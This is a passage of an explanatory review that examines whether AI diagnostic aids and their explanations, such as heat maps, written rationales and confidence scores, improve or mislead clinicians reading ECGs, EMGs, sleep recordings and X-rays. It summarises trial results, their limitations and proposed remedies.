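Newer ECG software can change what doctors detect. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compares AI-assisted readings with physicians' own readings of the same ECGs. The AI-assisted readings detected 96.7% of heart attacks with ST elevation, while the physicians detected 68.3%. However, the AI-assisted readings correctly ruled out such a heart attack in only 75.9% of the other patients, compared with 84.5% for the physicians. Among 100 patients with such a heart attack and 100 without, that would mean about 28 more heart attacks found and nine more false alarms. The sample contained few heart attacks, so the estimated gain is imprecise. The study also tested AI assistance as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

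The same limitation applies to a randomised trial of EMG reports. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues, 2025), a group of language-model agents drafted reports from patients' histories and the tables and figures of their EMG and nerve conduction tests. For 100 patients, a physician revised the AI's draft, and for another 100, a physician wrote the report without AI. Specialists who didn't know how the reports had been produced gave each set of reports an average quality score of 0.94 out of 1, while the unrevised drafts scored 0.70.

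The drafts often explained why a finding was normal or abnormal, but no group received drafts without those explanations. The scores left little room for improvement, and only three physicians took part. Only two of the 200 patients had a myopathy, so the trial provides almost no evidence about distinguishing muscle disease from nerve disease.

A study of sleep recordings comes closer to testing explanations of a physiological signal. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that show up in brain-wave recordings. The AI gave its suggestions either from the start or after the person had marked the recording alone. The study tested each timing with bare labels and with explanations, which were confidence scores and marks on the influential parts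 of the signals. When the suggestions came after the person's own marking, those with explanations improved performance by about 30% over bare labels.

However, each condition used a different patient's recording. In the later check, the AI itself scored 0.85 on the recording with explanations and 0.79 on the one without, on a measure that heavily penalises missed arousals. Some of the 30% may therefore come from better suggestions. When the AI helped from the start, it scored lower on the recording with explanations (0.74) than on the one without (0.80), which put the explanations at a disadvantage.

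The standard of correctness is also a problem, because Kraft's team compared the answers with a single expert's marks for each recording, taken from the same data that had trained the AI. Anyone who followed the AI closely would tend to score well, even where other experts would have disagreed. The people marking the recordings often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.11.

### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

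The largest of these experiments on wrong AI advice used chest X-rays. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

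| AI input | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They could therefore have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss, but even then clinicians would have been more accurate without the AI.

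One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. This was a clue to the model's fault, but clinicians' accuracy hardly recovered. A faithful explanation helps only if the clinician recognises what it reveals. On an ECG heat map, a doctor could easily mistake colour caused by electrical hum for the model's response to fibrillatory waves.

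Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from seeing the scans again, because the conditions came one after another. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

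### When the explanation is text

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. Their 85 participants were mostly doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with an AI's suggestion: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. A model trained on radiology reports wrote each explanation after choosing its label.

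Written explanations alone made participants rely too much on the AI. Adding a heat map reduced this effect, and the combination was the most useful kind of explanation. The map may have helped by showing participants where to check what the text described.

Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Explanations with many errors helped participants reject wrong suggestions but could also make them doubt right ones. Explanations with mostly correct information supported right suggestions but misled participants when the suggestion was wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree.

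An explanation can therefore be grounded and still make a decision worse. For example, a model might diagnose atrial fibrillation from recording C, the invented ECG with one premature beat, and cite the recording's correct RR intervals as evidence. A doctor who confirms the intervals may feel that she has confirmed the diagnosis too.

Explanations from a large language model did better in a later experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

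| Advice from GPT-4 | Share of cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% for the first |
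| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists did 7.2 points better with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning than with its diagnosis alone (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their other results give this little support, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 made so few mistakes, however, that this comparison is rough.

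GPT-4 was also right in one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, which could account for part of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got either right under every kind of advice or wrong under every kind, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from better answers, and the experiment doesn't show exactly how much came from the reasons.

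### Harms in practice

Doctors have given patients unnecessary treatment because of wrong ECG labels. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two rhythms. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 patients. Primary care physicians failed to correct it in 36 cases, and 12 patients received inappropriate blood-thinning treatment. An earlier study, which *Black Box Warning* summarises, found that clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs in 10%. Adding a convincing explanation to a wrong label could make the error harder to catch, but nobody seems to have documented a patient harmed this way.

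False reassurance is harder to observe, because a patient whose disease the software missed may go home. Opportunities for it are common, since 58% of the misread ECGs in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* had a missed finding and 57% had a false one. A rationale that correctly describes a normal heart rate and normal P waves could distract clinicians from an abnormal ST segment. This harm is still hypothetical for explained ECGs, although the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues shows that correct details can make clinicians accept a wrong label.

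Doctors might also mistake an artefact for a sign of disease because an explanation presents it as one. Jia and colleagues warn that small disturbances in a signal can shift a heat map, so a noisy ECG could produce a misleading one. The finding that clinicians reading X-rays gained little from maps of irrelevant features is indirect evidence of this risk, but it doesn't show the mistake happening with an ECG.

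Fluent advice could also lead to needless tests. In the EMG trial, the AI's drafts contained an average of 3.54 recommendations, including weight-loss programmes for every patient with a body mass index over 30. Physicians deleted most of them, but their final reports still averaged 0.5 recommendations, against 0.09 in reports written without AI. The reviewers classed none of the remaining ones as irrelevant, so some may have been useful, and the trial did not show that patients had unnecessary tests. The risk would be greater with a model that often reports disease in healthy people. Jia and colleagues reported a specificity of around 30% for general language models on children's ECGs, which means a false alarm for about 70 of every 100 children without the condition.

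The effect on clinicians' time is better documented. Kraft and colleagues found that both explanations and using the AI for a later check made the work take longer. In the EMG trial, the drafts averaged 205 words and the revised reports 93, and the physicians rated the system 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload. They blamed an awkward interface and poor integration with their reporting software, so part of the burden did not come from the explanations. Gorenshtein and colleagues expect that showing the reasoning behind every element of a report would have slowed the physicians further.

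### Remedies that researchers have tried

Showing doctors several possible diagnoses is meant to keep them from fixing on the first. In the ECG experiment by Novotny and colleagues, the junior doctors did better with four suggestions than with one or none. But one of the four was always correct, so a doctor who could rule out two had an even chance of guessing right. The doctors also always saw the four suggestions on their third reading of the same ECGs. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 ranked its five suggestions, and the right one was sometimes missing. The list brought no significant gain, and radiologists often adopted a top-ranked suggestion that was wrong. A list may therefore help only when it doesn't present one diagnosis as the most likely.

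Software could also show how certain it is. *SPICED-ACS* (Knoery, Bond and colleagues) tested this in 2019 with 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff, who decided whether each of 36 ECGs showed a heart attack with ST elevation. Some ECGs came with an invented percentage showing how certain the computer was of that diagnosis. The paper concludes that these percentages improved accuracy, but its own counts suggest the opposite. Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a percentage (74%). Subtracting these from the paper's totals gives 574 of 727 without one (79%).

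A high percentage roughly halved the odds of a correct answer, equivalent to a fall from 79% to about 65%. Only a third of the ECGs showed such a heart attack, and the percentages were not based on a real assessment of the tracing, so a high one was probably wrong more often than right. The result suggests that misplaced certainty can lead to wrong answers. Testing whether accurate estimates of uncertainty help would require percentages that match how often the software is right, so that labels marked 90% are correct nine times out of ten.

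Clinicians could also read the signal before they see the AI's answer. In the sleep study, seeing the AI's answer afterwards improved the count of arousals, but most participants preferred help from the start, which was faster. In an emergency, a doctor may not have time for two readings.

For ECGs, a natural remedy is to show measurements that the doctor can check on the tracing. The software could mark the RR intervals and the places where it searched for P waves, alongside its conclusion. The X-ray result for text combined with heat maps makes this promising, but researchers don't seem to have tested it on ECG readers. The choice of measurements would matter as much as their accuracy, since correct RR intervals alone can support a wrong diagnosis, as with recording C.

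Developers could instead leave the explanation out. The chest X-ray and brain scan experiments suggest that doctors would lose little without heat maps and would save the time they spend studying them. But the junior doctors who accepted wrong ECG suggestions in 31% to 42% of cases had seen no explanations, so removing explanations would not by itself stop doctors from following a wrong label.
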